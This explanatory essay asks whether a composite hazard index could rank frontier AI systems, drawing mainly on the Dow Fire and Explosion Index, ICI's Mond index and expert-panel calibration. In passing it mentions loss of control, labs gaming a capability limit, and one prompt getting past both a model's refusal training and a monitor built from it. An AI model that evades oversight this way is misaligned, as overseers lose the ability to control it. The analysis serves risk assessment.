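# Could a composite hazard index rank frontier AI systems by catastrophic potential?

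## What a hazard index is and why one might be wanted for AI

A composite hazard index is a single number for how dangerous something is. An engineer scores several features, such as the toxicity, quantity and pressure of the materials in a chemical plant, and combines the scores by a fixed rule. Chemical companies have ranked plants this way since the 1960s, when Dow Chemical introduced its Fire and Explosion Index, and US pipeline operators later ranked sections of pipe similarly.

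People who build and regulate AI now have a similar sorting problem. They worry that some frontier systems, meaning the most capable ones, could help cause a catastrophe, and they can't examine every system equally closely. An index that ranked the systems could help them set priorities, but it's less clear whether the ranking would be meaningful.

### Hazard and risk

Suppose a water treatment plant keeps a tank of chlorine, a poisonous gas that could kill people downwind if a lot of it leaked. The plant then adds a scrubber, a machine that draws in leaking gas and neutralises it before it reaches the open air. The hazard is the same because the tank holds as much chlorine as before, but the risk is lower because a leak is now less likely to hurt anyone.

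Hazard is the capacity of a material, a plant or an AI system to cause harm, ignoring any protective measures. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm with those measures in place. A table of chemical safety terms on InformIT gives a pressurised tank containing 500 kg of ammonia as an example of a hazard, without mentioning valves or alarms.

Risk also has a standard formula, likelihood times consequence, which appears in *Pipeline Risk Modeling* (2020), a guide from the US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration. In a made-up example, a chlorine leak would injure 200 people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, so the expected harm is 0.2 injuries a year. A scrubber that catches nine leaks in ten reduces that to 0.02, but a leak it missed would still injure 200 people.

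US chemical safety rules make plant owners look at both quantities. An owner must calculate how far the gas from a worst-case release would spread. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's guidance page *Active mitigation systems (e.g., scrubbers) and alternative release scenarios*, that calculation may include passive protection, such as a wall around the tank, but not an active system like a scrubber. The owner then analyses a second, more likely release, and can count the scrubber if it would survive whatever caused the leak. The same condition matters for AI. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a safeguard, but it may not survive a theft of the model, because the thief can retrain it.

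AI companies make a similar distinction in their safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes two kinds of threshold. A capability threshold, which is close to hazard, marks abilities that could enable extreme harm if the company released the model without extra safeguards. A deployment threshold, which is close to risk, concerns whether the model is safe enough to release or train further with its safeguards in place, though companies also consider how well society could cope. An index of hazard in the strict sense would score only the abilities, so a lab would get no credit for excellent safeguards.

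### From several scores to one number

Two imaginary chemical stores are each scored from 0 to 10 on toxicity, quantity and pressure. Store A gets 9, 3 and 4, and store B gets 5, 7 and 5. These scored features are the inputs of the index, and the arithmetic that combines them is its aggregation rule. If the rule is a plain sum, A scores 16 and B scores 17, so B ranks as more hazardous.

Plenty of indices outside engineering work like this. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) cites a count of more than 160, in fields from the environment to technology, and describes a long-running dispute about them. Supporters think a single summary figure captures something real and gets policymakers' attention. Critics would publish only the separate indicators, because they consider the weights (how much each indicator counts) arbitrary. The OECD doesn't try to settle the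 dispute, but it says that building an index depends more on the builder's craftsmanship than on agreed scientific rules. The same would be true of an AI index, at least at first.

An index is only one of the four kinds of risk model that PHMSA distinguishes. The table gives invented examples of the answer a pipeline operator might get from each kind when asking how likely an excavator is to hit a buried pipe.

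| Kind of model | What comes out | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative | A category, usually from a grid | "High" |
| Relative, or index | A score without units | 70 |
| Quantitative system | A figure in real units | 0.002 hits per mile per year |
| Probabilistic | A range of such figures, with probabilities | Probably between 0.0005 and 0.01 hits per mile per year |

An index model and a quantitative model can start from the same facts, such as how often people dig nearby, how deep the pipe lies, and whether diggers call the service that marks buried pipes. The index model scores each fact and usually adds up the scores. The quantitative model estimates how often diggers will hit the pipe by combining the likelihoods that someone digs there, that the warning system fails, and that the pipe is within reach. This frequency has a meaning outside the model in a way that an index score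 does not. PHMSA points out that a pipe segment that scores 70 is not twice as risky as one that scores 35. The operator knows only that the model ranks it higher.

PHMSA considers index models suitable for choosing which pipes to inspect first and for spotting measures that might reduce risk. An operator using an index needs further analysis to compare those measures, weigh their costs or set the time between inspections. PHMSA rates probabilistic models as best practice for all these decisions.

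The usual reason for using an index instead of a probabilistic model of AI catastrophe is a lack of data. Nuclear engineers can often work from historical failure rates for components, while estimates of AI risk, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, are mostly qualitative, and the numbers that do exist often come from asking experts. PHMSA would not accept this reason from a pipeline operator. It argues that every kind of model has to use the available data, and that a probabilistic one at least shows how uncertain the result is.

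That's a good argument, but it only partly applies to AI. Engineers know a lot about how corrosion eats through a steel wall, but nobody has an equally solid account of how a model's skill at virology leads to deaths. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a field without stable scientific consensus. Someone could build an index without such an account, but it would then be hard to say exactly what the index measured.

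### Which systems, and which catastrophes

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, together with the tools and access that people give it. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions and planning a trip. The definition includes tools and access because a model with an internet connection and permission to run programs has more ways to cause harm than the same model limited to replying in text.

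This generality makes scoring harder than it is for a tank. A chlorine tank can go wrong in a handful of ways, all of which involve chlorine. With AI, people usually have three rather different kinds of catastrophe in mind:

- Biological and chemical weapons. The fear is that AI could let people with few resources develop weapons that only a small number of well-resourced groups could make before. Company policies usually put radiological and nuclear weapons under the same heading.
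- Cyberattack. AI could help attackers find weak points in software and break into critical infrastructure, perhaps hitting several essential services at once.
- Loss of control. An AI system could pursue aims that conflict with what people want, or AI could take over AI research and improve faster than anyone can supervise.

The Frontier Model Forum found that each of its members' policies covered at least two of these domains (it classes loss of control under "advanced autonomous behavior"). It also noted that weapons and cyberattacks have historical precedents, while loss of control has none. A single index would have to put all three on one scale despite this difference. Someone would have to decide what level of hacking skill should count as much as a given level of skill at growing pathogens, and no obvious source gives the answer.

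There is also no standard threshold for how much harm makes an event a catastrophe. The Forum describes a catastrophe as severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. It cites the UK's National Risk Register, which uses the word for an event that kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. An unlikely scenario can still count if there is a believable path to the harm.

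### What people would use a ranking for

The least demanding use of a ranking is choosing which systems to test first. Thorough testing takes a lot of time and scarce experts, and Ziosi and colleagues list ranking as an established way to decide where to focus efforts to reduce risk. The order can be rough, since it hardly matters if the fourth most hazardous system is ranked sixth. But a large error, such as ranking the second most hazardous system fortieth, may delay an urgent test by months.

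An index that triggers legal duties needs a threshold, the value at which the duties begin. It has to be reliable near that value, even if it's imprecise elsewhere. Chemical law uses a simple measure, weight, and EPA rules set the threshold at 2,500 pounds for chlorine and 10,000 pounds for anhydrous ammonia. An inspector can check a weight, and a company can't easily dispute it.

AI companies are now discussing a threshold of their own. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want labs to agree on those limits and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is a single measure rather than a composite index, but it would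 be used to set thresholds, which is what people might want an index for. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be or who would check that labs keep to it.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw three problems with a limit based on this one: the measure misses much of what makes models capable, labs could easily game it, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that the measure doesn't capture. These objections would matter little if the measure were only used to choose which model to test next, but a limit would bind companies that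 have a lot of money at stake.

A ranking could also help decide whether to give the public, vetted customers or only the developer's own staff access to a system. That decision also depends on which safeguards work in each setting, so it requires a measure closer to risk than hazard alone. The Frontier Model Forum gives Meta's policy as an example. As of 2025, a model's risk level under that policy depended partly on whether Meta planned a closed deployment, a limited release or a release of the model's weights, the file of numbers that lets anyone run the model themselves.

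Access decisions also need detail that a total score omits. If a model is alarmingly good at biology but mediocre at hacking, a company might reasonably let a security firm use it with the biology blocked. A single score of 70 wouldn't show that option. The OECD lists this among the general drawbacks of composite indicators, which can hide serious failings in one dimension and make it harder to work out what to fix.

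The last job of a hazard index is to track change over time. Ranking the systems isn't enough for this, because a ten-point rise has to mean the same thing this year as it did last year. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* shows what such a measure can look like for capability, though not for hazard. Epoch AI, a research group, builds it by combining many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length before answering came out. Models without that training have gained 6 points a year. This means capability has grown more than twice as fast at the frontier only if a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, but the 90% error ranges Epoch AI publishes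 for them overlap, so even the order of those two is uncertain.

Tracking also needs a fixed baseline. Some companies judge a model by what it adds to the tools people already have, so its score could fall just because a competitor released something similar. An index with a moving baseline would miss the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum worries about, where many models each add a little risk and the total grows without any one of them crossing a threshold.

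People can track AI without an index. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures that measure how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. Anthropic keeps them separate, as non-aggregators do, and this may well be the better approach for tracking because readers can see which figure has changed.

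### Three tests for an index

Because these jobs differ so much, "does the index work?" is too vague a question. Three narrower ones are more useful.

The order of a ranking can depend on arbitrary choices of scale and weight. In the example of the two chemical stores, B came out ahead of A by 17 to 16. If toxicity counts double, A leads by 25 to 22, though neither store has changed. Choices of scale can be harder to notice. One of the OECD's examples is the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations index of countries. It includes telephones and electricity as logarithms, so that each further increase counts for less in countries that already have plenty. That is a sensible judgment, and an AI index would involve many like it. The OECD advises builders to vary such choices and see how much the results change. If two AI systems swap places under equally reasonable choices, the index gives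 no good reason to rank one above the other.

One test of a hazard index is whether its ranking agrees with outside evidence. PHMSA tells pipeline operators to check a model's results against their failure history and expert judgment. When the results and the experts disagree, either could be wrong, and PHMSA considers it a benefit when a model finds something the experts had missed. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so the evidence has to come from smaller incidents, experiments and expert rankings. Experts' approval of the ranking counts as outside evidence only if they didn't also set the index's weights.

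PHMSA's overriding principle for any risk model is that it should help the decision it serves, and the OECD likewise judges an index partly by its fitness for purpose. Even an accurate ranking of which frontier systems to test first changes nothing if a regulator already tests them all in full. A crude index that gets a few placings wrong might still be worth having if the alternative is to test systems in the order they arrive.

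## How the Dow Fire and Explosion Index produces a number

The Dow Fire and Explosion Index, an obvious model for a hazard index for AI, scores one part of a plant at a time by multiplying three numbers:

index = material factor × F1 × F2

The material factor describes what is in the equipment. F1 and F2 describe what the plant does with it.

Dow Chemical first issued the index in 1964. According to *Application of DOW's fire and explosion index hazard classification guide* (1997), Dow based it on a classification guide from Factory Mutual, a US insurer. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) has published it since 1966, and the seventh edition, from 1994, is still current. That edition kept the basic method. *Improved fire and explosion index hazard classification* (Scheffler, 1994) describes its changes, including better data on chemicals and a table that translates scores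 into words such as "moderate".

AIChE's *Dow's Fire & Explosion Index Hazard Classification Guide* (1994) estimates the largest loss that could realistically happen. It leaves out the worst accidents imaginable, such as a reactor's whole contents turning to vapour at once and catching fire, because they are rare, although insurers usually plan for them. This approach suits a company budgeting for fires, but it would suit an AI index less well, since the catastrophes people most want such an index to cover are rare or have never happened.

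### Scoring a process unit

The engineer first chooses a process unit to score. *Dow Fire & Explosion Index* (Hemmer, 2023), a tutorial from the chemical company SABIC, defines a process unit as a group of equipment with natural end points such as tanks and pumps. Where those end points lie can change the score a lot. In one of the tutorial's examples, several reactors and a wash vessel share pipework, so the engineer counts all 133,000 pounds of their contents together, and quantity becomes the largest penalty in the score.

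The engineer scores one material in the unit at a time. If the unit contains both a flammable liquid and an explosive dust, the engineer does the calculation for each and reports the higher result.

The material factor runs from 1 to 40 and represents how fast a material could release energy by burning or reacting. It comes from two US National Fire Protection Association ratings, for flammability and reactivity, each from 0 to 4. *The Integration of Dow's Fire and Explosion Index into Process Design* (Suardin, 2005) reproduces the values for liquids and gases.

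| Flammability | Reactivity 0 | Reactivity 1 | Reactivity 2 | Reactivity 3 | Reactivity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 14 | 24 | 29 | 40 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 24 | 29 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 24 | 29 | 40 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 24 | 29 | 40 |
| 4 | 21 | 21 | 24 | 29 | 40 |

The material factor is the larger of two values, one set by the material's flammability rating and the other by its reactivity rating. Once the reactivity rating reaches 2, flammability no longer affects the material factor. If the rating that sets the material factor is wrong, the index will be wrong too.

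The ratings apply up to 140°F (60°C), and hotter materials may need an adjustment. Toluene, a common solvent, has a flammability rating of 3 and a reactivity rating of 0, which give it a material factor of 16. Hemmer describes a plant that uses toluene at 250°F, which raises its flammability rating by one and its material factor to 21.

F1 and F2 both start at 1, and the engineer adds penalties to them. F1 covers six general features that mostly affect how bad an accident would be. F2 covers twelve more specific ones that mostly affect how likely it is. These are some of the penalties:

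| Feature | Factor | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction that gives off heat | F1 | 0.3 if mild, up to 1.25 for nitration |
| Enclosed or indoor unit | F1 | 0.25 to 0.9 |
| Poor drainage or spill control | F1 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Toxic material | F2 | 0.2 times its health rating, so at most 0.8 |
| Explosive dust | F2 | 0.25 to 2, with finer dust scoring higher |
| Leaking joints and seals | F2 | 0.1 to 1.5 |
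| Large pump or compressor | F2 | 0.5 |
| Quantity of flammable material | F2 | From a curve based on its total energy |

Suppose a company runs a mild heat-releasing reaction outdoors, in about five tonnes of warm toluene. The material factor is 16. F1 and F2 each start at 1. For F1, the engineer adds 0.3 for the reaction and 0.5 because the wall around the equipment would contain a spill but leave everything inside the wall exposed, so F1 is 1.8. For F2, the engineer adds 0.4 for toxicity, 0.5 for a large pump, 0.2 for running slightly above atmospheric pressure and 0.4 for the quantity, so F2 is 2.5. Multiplying F1 by F2 gives F3, which is 4.5. The index is the material factor times F3, or 16 × 4.5 = 72.

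Because the factors multiply, the number of points a penalty adds depends on the other factors. Adding 0.5 to F1 would raise this unit's score from 72 to 92, but if its material factor were 4, the same penalty would add only 5 points. That seems right for fires, since bad drainage matters more when the spilled liquid burns well. An AI index could work similarly, with internet access adding more to the score of a system that is good at hacking.

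The seventh edition sorts scores into five bands. SABIC uses the bands to decide how closely its engineers should study a process.

| Index | Degree of hazard | What SABIC requires, according to Hemmer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | Light | A checklist |
| 61–96 | Moderate | A structured "what if" review |
| 97–127 | Intermediate | A "what if" review or a full hazard and operability study |
| 128–158 | Heavy | A full study, and a redesign to reach a lower band if the process is to be used |
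| 159 and up | Severe | The same as for heavy |

The toluene unit is moderate, so it would get a "what if" review.

The engineer's judgment can move a unit across these bands. Hemmer scores a reactor that treats an organic compound with nitric acid. The standard penalty for nitration is 1.25, because the reaction is easy to lose control of. In this reactor the compound makes up only 10% of the mixture and the acid absorbs heat, so Hemmer thinks the guide would allow 0.5, but chooses 1.0 to be cautious. With a material factor of 24 and an F2 of 2.5, a penalty of 1.0 gives an index of 120, which is intermediate. A penalty of 0.5 would have given 90, or moderate, and the standard 1.25 would have given 135, or heavy. A competent engineer could reasonably choose any of the three, and that choice could determine whether SABIC gives the reactor a "what if" review or sends it back for redesign.

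People even differ on the arithmetic. Jensen and Jørgensen (2007), in *Taking Credit for Loss Control Measures in the Plant*, limit F3 to 8, which they take to be the guide's rule. Suardin applies that limit only later, when estimating damage. Jensen and Jørgensen scored an indoor reactor for making aniline, a chemical used in dyes, with an F1 of 3.25 and an F2 of 3.5. F3, the product of the two, would be about 11.4, giving the reactor a score of 182, which is severe. Limiting F3 to 8 lowers the score to 128, which is barely heavy.

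### From a score to metres and dollars

Unlike many indices, the Dow method also uses its score to estimate what a fire would cost. To do this, it draws a circle around the equipment with a radius of 0.256 metres for each point of the score. The table continues the toluene example, assuming that nearby equipment would cost $5,000 per square metre to replace and that the plant has fairly good protection.

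| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of exposure | 0.256 × 72 | 18.4 m |
| Area of exposure | π × radius² | About 1,067 m² |
| Value inside the circle | 1,067 × $5,000 | $5.3 million |
| Damage factor | From the curve for material factor 16, at F3 = 4.5 | 0.49 |
| Loss without protection | 0.49 × $5.3 million | $2.6 million |
| Loss with protection | 0.6 × $2.6 million | $1.6 million |

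An engineer who has only the original cost of the equipment multiplies it by 0.82, because a fire won't destroy things like roads and foundations, and then adjusts for inflation. The damage factor is the share of the remaining value that the accident would destroy. It depends on the material factor and F3, which the engineer has already used once. Jensen and Jørgensen plotted the guide's damage curves and concluded that they may overestimate damage for the least hazardous materials.

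The 0.6 in the last row is the loss control credit factor. The guide lists 22 kinds of protective measure in three groups: process control, isolation of materials and fire protection. The engineer assigns a number below 1 to each measure the plant has, then multiplies these numbers together. Most measures lower the product only slightly. Emergency power gets 0.98 and good operating instructions can get 0.91, though a sprinkler system can get as little as 0.74. Hemmer expects the product to fall between 0.35 and 0.75.

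Multiplying the credits assumes that the measures work independently, which can overstate their combined effect. Two measures that depend on the same power supply may fail together. AI safeguards could also fail together if, for example, the same prompt gets past both a model's refusal training and a monitor built from that model.

The last step is to estimate how long the plant would be shut. The guide's chart, which uses 1986 dollars, gives about 28 days for a $1.6 million loss, with a range of roughly 15 to 46. The cost of the shutdown is 70% of the value of the lost production. If the plant makes $3 million of product a month, the shutdown costs about $1.9 million, more than the fire damage.

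Managers can use these figures to compare the cost of a safety upgrade with the loss it might prevent, which they couldn't do with a score of 72 alone. But the conversion magnifies errors. The area grows with the square of the index, so a score that is 10% too high makes the area 21% too large, even before the damage factor adds its own error. Raising the nitration reactor's score from 90 to 135 would make its area 2.25 times as large.

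### Should protection lower the score?

The credits reduce the estimated loss but not the index. The toluene unit scores 72 with or without an emergency shutdown system. Gupta, Khemani and Mannan (2003), in *Calculation of Fire and Explosion Index (F&EI) Value*, argued that ignoring protection makes a plant look more hazardous than it is, spreads its equipment too far apart, raises its insurance costs and alarms the public unnecessarily.

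They proposed an "Offset" index, which multiplies the original index by the square root of the credit factor. The square root keeps the estimated loss the same as if the credit were applied at the end. Loss depends on area, and area depends on the index squared, so multiplying the index by √0.6 multiplies the area by 0.6. The toluene unit's score falls from 72 to about 56, and its hazard from moderate to light.

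The change can be larger for a hazardous unit with good protection. Suardin repeats a calculation by Gupta, Khemani and Mannan for a reactor that makes ammonia. The reactor has an index of 161.7 (severe) and a credit factor of 0.479, so its Offset index would be about 112 (intermediate).

Jensen and Jørgensen replied that the proposal confuses hazard with risk. A control computer or a foam system can make an accident less likely or less damaging, but either can fail, and the material in the unit stays just as hazardous. They were especially worried about spacing, because engineers can use the radius of exposure to place units far enough apart that a fire in one doesn't spread to the next. The Offset index would shrink the toluene unit's radius from 18.4 to 14.3 metres. An engineer who relied on it might put another unit 15 metres away, where a fire could reach it despite the control computer.

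I.e., a measure that prevents fires is no reason to plan for smaller ones.

Jensen and Jørgensen saw one use for the Offset index, which is to compare the costs and benefits of different protective measures while a plant is still being designed.

For that purpose they proposed a risk index, which multiplies the Dow index by 0.454 and by the square root of the product of the credit and damage factors. Its separate bands are labelled as degrees of risk rather than hazard. The toluene unit scores about 18, a light risk. They tried the index on the aniline reactor, which had once run out of control, and on a small distillation column that students had operated for 20 years without major problems. The reactor came out as an intermediate risk and the column as a light one, which is the right order. But the Dow index also ranked them in that order, at 128 and 39, so the test doesn't show that the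 new index is better.

Jensen and Jørgensen are right about spacing, and I think the distinction they draw is the right one for a hazard index.

The Dow index doesn't strictly exclude protective measures from its hazard score. Good ventilation halves the penalty for an indoor unit, an inert gas halves the penalty for dust, and storage racks without built-in sprinklers get an extra 0.2. These adjustments change F1 or F2, and therefore the score. Anyone building an AI index would have to separate hazards from safeguards more carefully. If a lab's score fell whenever it added a monitor, a very capable system with good monitoring could rank below a weaker system with none, and the ranking would no longer show which system would be worse if its safeguards failed.

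Hazard indices also differ widely in how much they lower a score for the same safety measure. *Development and Application of Fire & Explosion Risk Index Methods* (Danzi, Bergamo and colleagues, 2018) applies three indices to a fire at a Thyssen-Krupp steel plant in Turin, where a burst line sprayed hydraulic oil into a small fire and seven workers died. It then recalculates each index as if the line had had an automatic shutdown system. With that change, the Dow score fell by 4%, the overall score on ICI's Mond index by 30%, and the Safety Weighted Hazard Index score by 75%.

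### What ICI's Mond index added

The Mond division of the British chemical company ICI developed the Mond index from Dow's in the 1970s. The Mond index scores a unit both with and without its protective features. In the procedure described in *Quantifying Inherent Safety of Chemical Process Routes* (Lawrence, 1996), the engineer first scores the unit without those features and looks for design changes that would lower the score. The engineer then applies "offsetting" factors for features such as control systems and firefighting equipment, and recalculates the scores. The results show the original hazard and how much of the improvement depends on the protective equipment working.

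ICI's Mond index also replaced Dow's single score with separate scores for fire, an explosion inside the unit and an explosion of escaped vapour, plus an overall score. It calculates the material factor from the heat the material gives off, and adds penalties for layout hazards, such as tall structures that could collapse onto neighbouring ones. It leaves out Dow's estimates of property damage and days lost.

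ICI made the changes partly to cover chemicals such as chlorine. Chlorine doesn't burn, and its fire ratings give it a Dow material factor of 1. With F3 limited to 8, a chlorine tank could never score above 8, however many people lived downwind. Ammonia burns poorly, so it also scores low. Suardin reproduces a textbook example in which a nitric acid plant with 1,100 pounds of liquid ammonia in its vaporiser scores 21, well inside the light band.

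Toxicity has little effect on a Dow score, even a high one. Suardin scored the storage tank in Bhopal, India, that released a toxic gas in 1984 and killed more than 2,000 people. The tank scored about 242, far into the severe band. But the penalty for toxicity can add no more than 0.8 to F2, and without it the tank would still have scored about 198, which is also severe.

ICI's first attempt to fix this didn't work well. *A Toxicity Hazard Index*, by Tyler, Thomas and colleagues, explains that the first edition of the Mond index had a separate toxicity score based on the threshold limit value, a limit meant for people who work with a chemical day after day. That limit can be a poor guide to what one short, intense release would do, and the scores contained many anomalies. In the second edition, in 1985, ICI dropped the toxicity score and kept only a penalty for the way toxic material slows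 an emergency response, which is also the reason for Dow's toxicity penalty.

Tyler and colleagues then designed a new toxicity index to use alongside the Mond index. The engineer imagines that the largest pipe in the unit breaks clean through, and estimates how fast vapour would escape (Q) and what concentration a worker could stand for five minutes without lasting injury (X). The base score is

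T = 2 ln(Q/X) − 3

The ratio Q/X roughly measures the area the gas would make dangerous. Tyler and colleagues took its logarithm because the ratio varies enormously from one unit to another, and they report trying several arbitrary functions until one gave a convenient range. Penalties for factors such as dense gas, nearby control rooms and housing beyond the site fence then raise the score.

The hardest part was choosing X, because published toxicity limits for the same chemical can differ widely. For a set of reactors containing chlorine, a limit of 3 parts per million gave a score of 383, and a limit of 30 gave 296. Tyler and colleagues considered this acceptable because a tenfold change in the limit moved a unit by only about half a category. The change is small largely because of the logarithm, which also means that a gas that really is ten times as toxic moves up by only about half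 a category.

Dow, too, came to score toxic releases separately, with its Chemical Exposure Index. Two companies with decades of accident experience found that they couldn't treat poisoning as just another penalty in a fire index. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control have even less in common than fire and poison gas, which is a good reason to start an AI index with separate scores.

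### What the number is meant for

Jensen and Jørgensen say the Dow index is meant to give a relative ranking of hazards and risks within an organisation. It isn't meant to declare a plant safe or unsafe. AIChE lists three purposes for the guide: estimating the damage from likely accidents, finding the equipment that could cause an accident or make it worse, and explaining the danger to managers. The guide's most important goal is to make engineers aware of what could go wrong in each part of a plant and help them find ways to reduce the losses. AIChE also warns that some penalties won't apply to a given plant and others may need adjusting, so users need to apply common sense.

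People tend to use the index for more than these modest aims. SABIC's rule that heavy and severe processes need a redesign turns a relative score into a threshold. Suardin similarly treated an index of 128, the bottom of the heavy band, as a limit when designing a reactor and distillation column. The reactor could otherwise have converted anywhere from 40% to 70% of its raw material, but the limit ruled out every design below 49%. A score of 128 doesn't mark any physical change in a plant, and the nitration example shows that one judgment can easily move a score by much more than a point.

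Comparing plants in different organisations or countries is harder still. *Application of DOW's fire and explosion index hazard classification guide* argues that the index mainly reflects experience in the United States, and that differences in training, attitudes, regulation and costs make its scores too low for plants in developing countries. Two plants with the same equipment and chemicals would get the same score even if only one had well-trained operators, which could give managers at the other plant a false sense of security.

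## What the indices were calibrated against

The Dow index adds 1.25 to F1 for a nitration and 0.5 to F2 for a large pump. Someone chose those numbers, and different ones would have ranked plants differently. Builders of hazard indices have calibrated them, which means setting or checking them against outside evidence, using records of past losses, expert panels' opinions, and statistical models fitted to incident reports.

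### Past losses

Dow's index has the most direct link to real accidents. Kidam, Hassim and Hurme, in *Enhancement of Inherent Safety in Chemical Industry*, write that its scoring values developed over a long time from industrial accident cases. For example, if plants with poor drainage kept having worse fires than expected from their scores, the index's editors could raise the drainage penalty. This approach suits fires because they are fairly common and their cost is known.

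Index builders have much less data on rarer accidents. *Progress in Inherently Safer Design for Chemical Processes* (Park, Pasman and El-Halwagi, 2022) describes an attempt to learn from 94 accidents that the US Chemical Safety Board investigated. For each accident, the researchers tried to record 12 properties of the chemicals and 5 of the process, along with how the accident unfolded and how much harm it did. Although these were high-profile accidents with detailed official reports, so much information was missing that the researchers couldn't say which features an index should include or how to weight them. They recommended a standard format for future reports. AI companies could agree on a format for their own incident reports before they have many incidents to describe.

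### Indices for plants that don't exist yet

Inherent safety indices are meant to help chemists choose the safest of several ways to make a product before anyone designs a plant, when there are no pumps or drains to score and no accidents to learn from. Inherent safety comes from the materials and the process itself, not from protective equipment, so these indices measure something close to hazard.

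The first was the Prototype Index of Inherent Safety (PIIS), which Edwards and Lawrence published in 1993. It has seven inputs: temperature, pressure, yield, quantity, toxicity, flammability and explosiveness. The Inherent Safety Index (ISI), from 1996, drops yield and adds inputs such as corrosion, heat of reaction and the type of equipment. A third index, i-Safe, followed in 2004 and was meant to separate routes with similar scores. In all three, the user adds up the scores for each step of a process, then adds the step totals.

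Most of the numbers in these indices came from judgment. Kidam and colleagues describe inherent safety indices in general as based on the personal opinions of experts, mainly academics and consultants, who disagreed about what to include and how to score it. An exception is ISI's equipment score, which draws on accident statistics and layout data, according to Heikkilä's *An index-based approach for the evaluation of inherent safety* (2000). Park and colleagues count 73 tools for assessing inherent safety, and they consider the reliability of the inputs uncertain until someone checks them against real incidents.

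### Lawrence's expert panel

Lawrence's thesis contains the most thorough check of an inherent safety index against expert opinion. Lawrence used a trial index, essentially PIIS, to score six routes to methyl methacrylate, the raw material for acrylic glass. The conventional route goes through acetone cyanohydrin and begins by making hydrogen cyanide. That first step scores 28 points, with 10 for running at 1,200°C, 1 for pressure, 4 for a yield of 64%, and 13 for hydrogen cyanide, the most hazardous chemical present. The whole route has six steps and scores 103. The safest route, which starts from tertiary butyl alcohol, has three steps and scores 47.

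Nobody knew the correct ranking, so Lawrence assembled a panel of eight safety specialists. They included Trevor Kletz, a leading advocate of inherent safety, and Frank Lees, who wrote a standard reference work on preventing industrial losses. Others came from ICI, BP Chemicals and consultancies. Five of the eight had ties to Loughborough University, where Lawrence was developing the index, so the panel wasn't fully independent.

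The panel answered three questionnaires:

- The first asked for a gut-feeling ranking of the six routes, in no more than two hours. The experts ranked the routes for major accidents, medium-sized ones and minor ones that disrupt the neighbourhood, and then overall.
- The second listed the individual steps in random order and asked for a score from 1 to 5 for each. Lawrence added these up to get a total for each route.
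- The third asked what was wrong with the trial index and which features mattered most.

Five of the eight then met to discuss the results.

The experts agreed well with each other. Lawrence measured this with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.80 for the overall gut-feeling rankings and 0.85 for the rankings built from step scores. All eight experts ranked the butyl alcohol route safest by gut feeling, though one tied it with another route. The panel as a whole also agreed with the trial index. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match exactly, was 0.83 for the gut-feeling ranking and 0.94 for the step scores. Lawrence concluded that the experts had validated the index for these six routes.

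The third questionnaire makes that conclusion look weaker. All seven experts who rated the features gave inventory, the quantity of material, the highest possible mark for importance. But the lowest inventory band in the trial index ran from 0.1 to 250 tonnes, and every step in the test fell inside it. Inventory therefore couldn't distinguish one step from another, so the index agreed with the panel without using the feature the experts considered most important.

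The experts also may not have answered quite the question Lawrence asked. Their rankings for major and minor accidents were almost the same, and at the meeting they said they had found the criteria hard to tell apart. A panel asked to rank AI systems by catastrophic potential could easily have the same problem and rank them by general capability instead.

The meeting also showed that the test was flawed, because an index could do well on it but could hardly fail. The experts accepted that agreement with their ranking would validate the index. But they had little practice at ranking chemical routes, so they thought disagreement among themselves might only show that they couldn't do the task.

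Lawrence then built a second index, which estimated how many people each route could kill and included storage tanks as well as reactors. Storage accounted for 153 of the 180 possible deaths on the cyanohydrin route. The propylene route, which the panel had ranked as the most dangerous by gut feeling, became the second safest. This may be partly because Lawrence had no toxicity results for the route's first step, which uses hydrogen fluoride. The rank correlation with the gut-feeling ranking fell to 0.37.

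The experts were given no information about storage, and the trial index included none, so comparing the two couldn't show that both had left out most of the danger. The same could happen with AI if a panel judges systems from the test results used to calculate the index. Close agreement between the panel and the index wouldn't show that those tests cover the ways a system could cause a catastrophe.

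### Did the indices just count steps?

Kidam and colleagues later compared the Dow index and the three inherent safety indices with Lawrence's panel. This table gives the rankings, where 1 is the safest, along with the panel's gut-feeling ranking and the number of steps in each route.

| Route | Steps | Panel, gut feeling | Panel, step scores added | PIIS | ISI | i-Safe | Dow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
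| Tertiary butyl alcohol | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 1 | 4 |
| Isobutylene | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1= | 3 | 2 |
| Ethylene via methyl propionate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ethylene via propionaldehyde | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4= | 5 | 5 |
| Propylene | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4= | 4 | 3 |
| Acetone cyanohydrin | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

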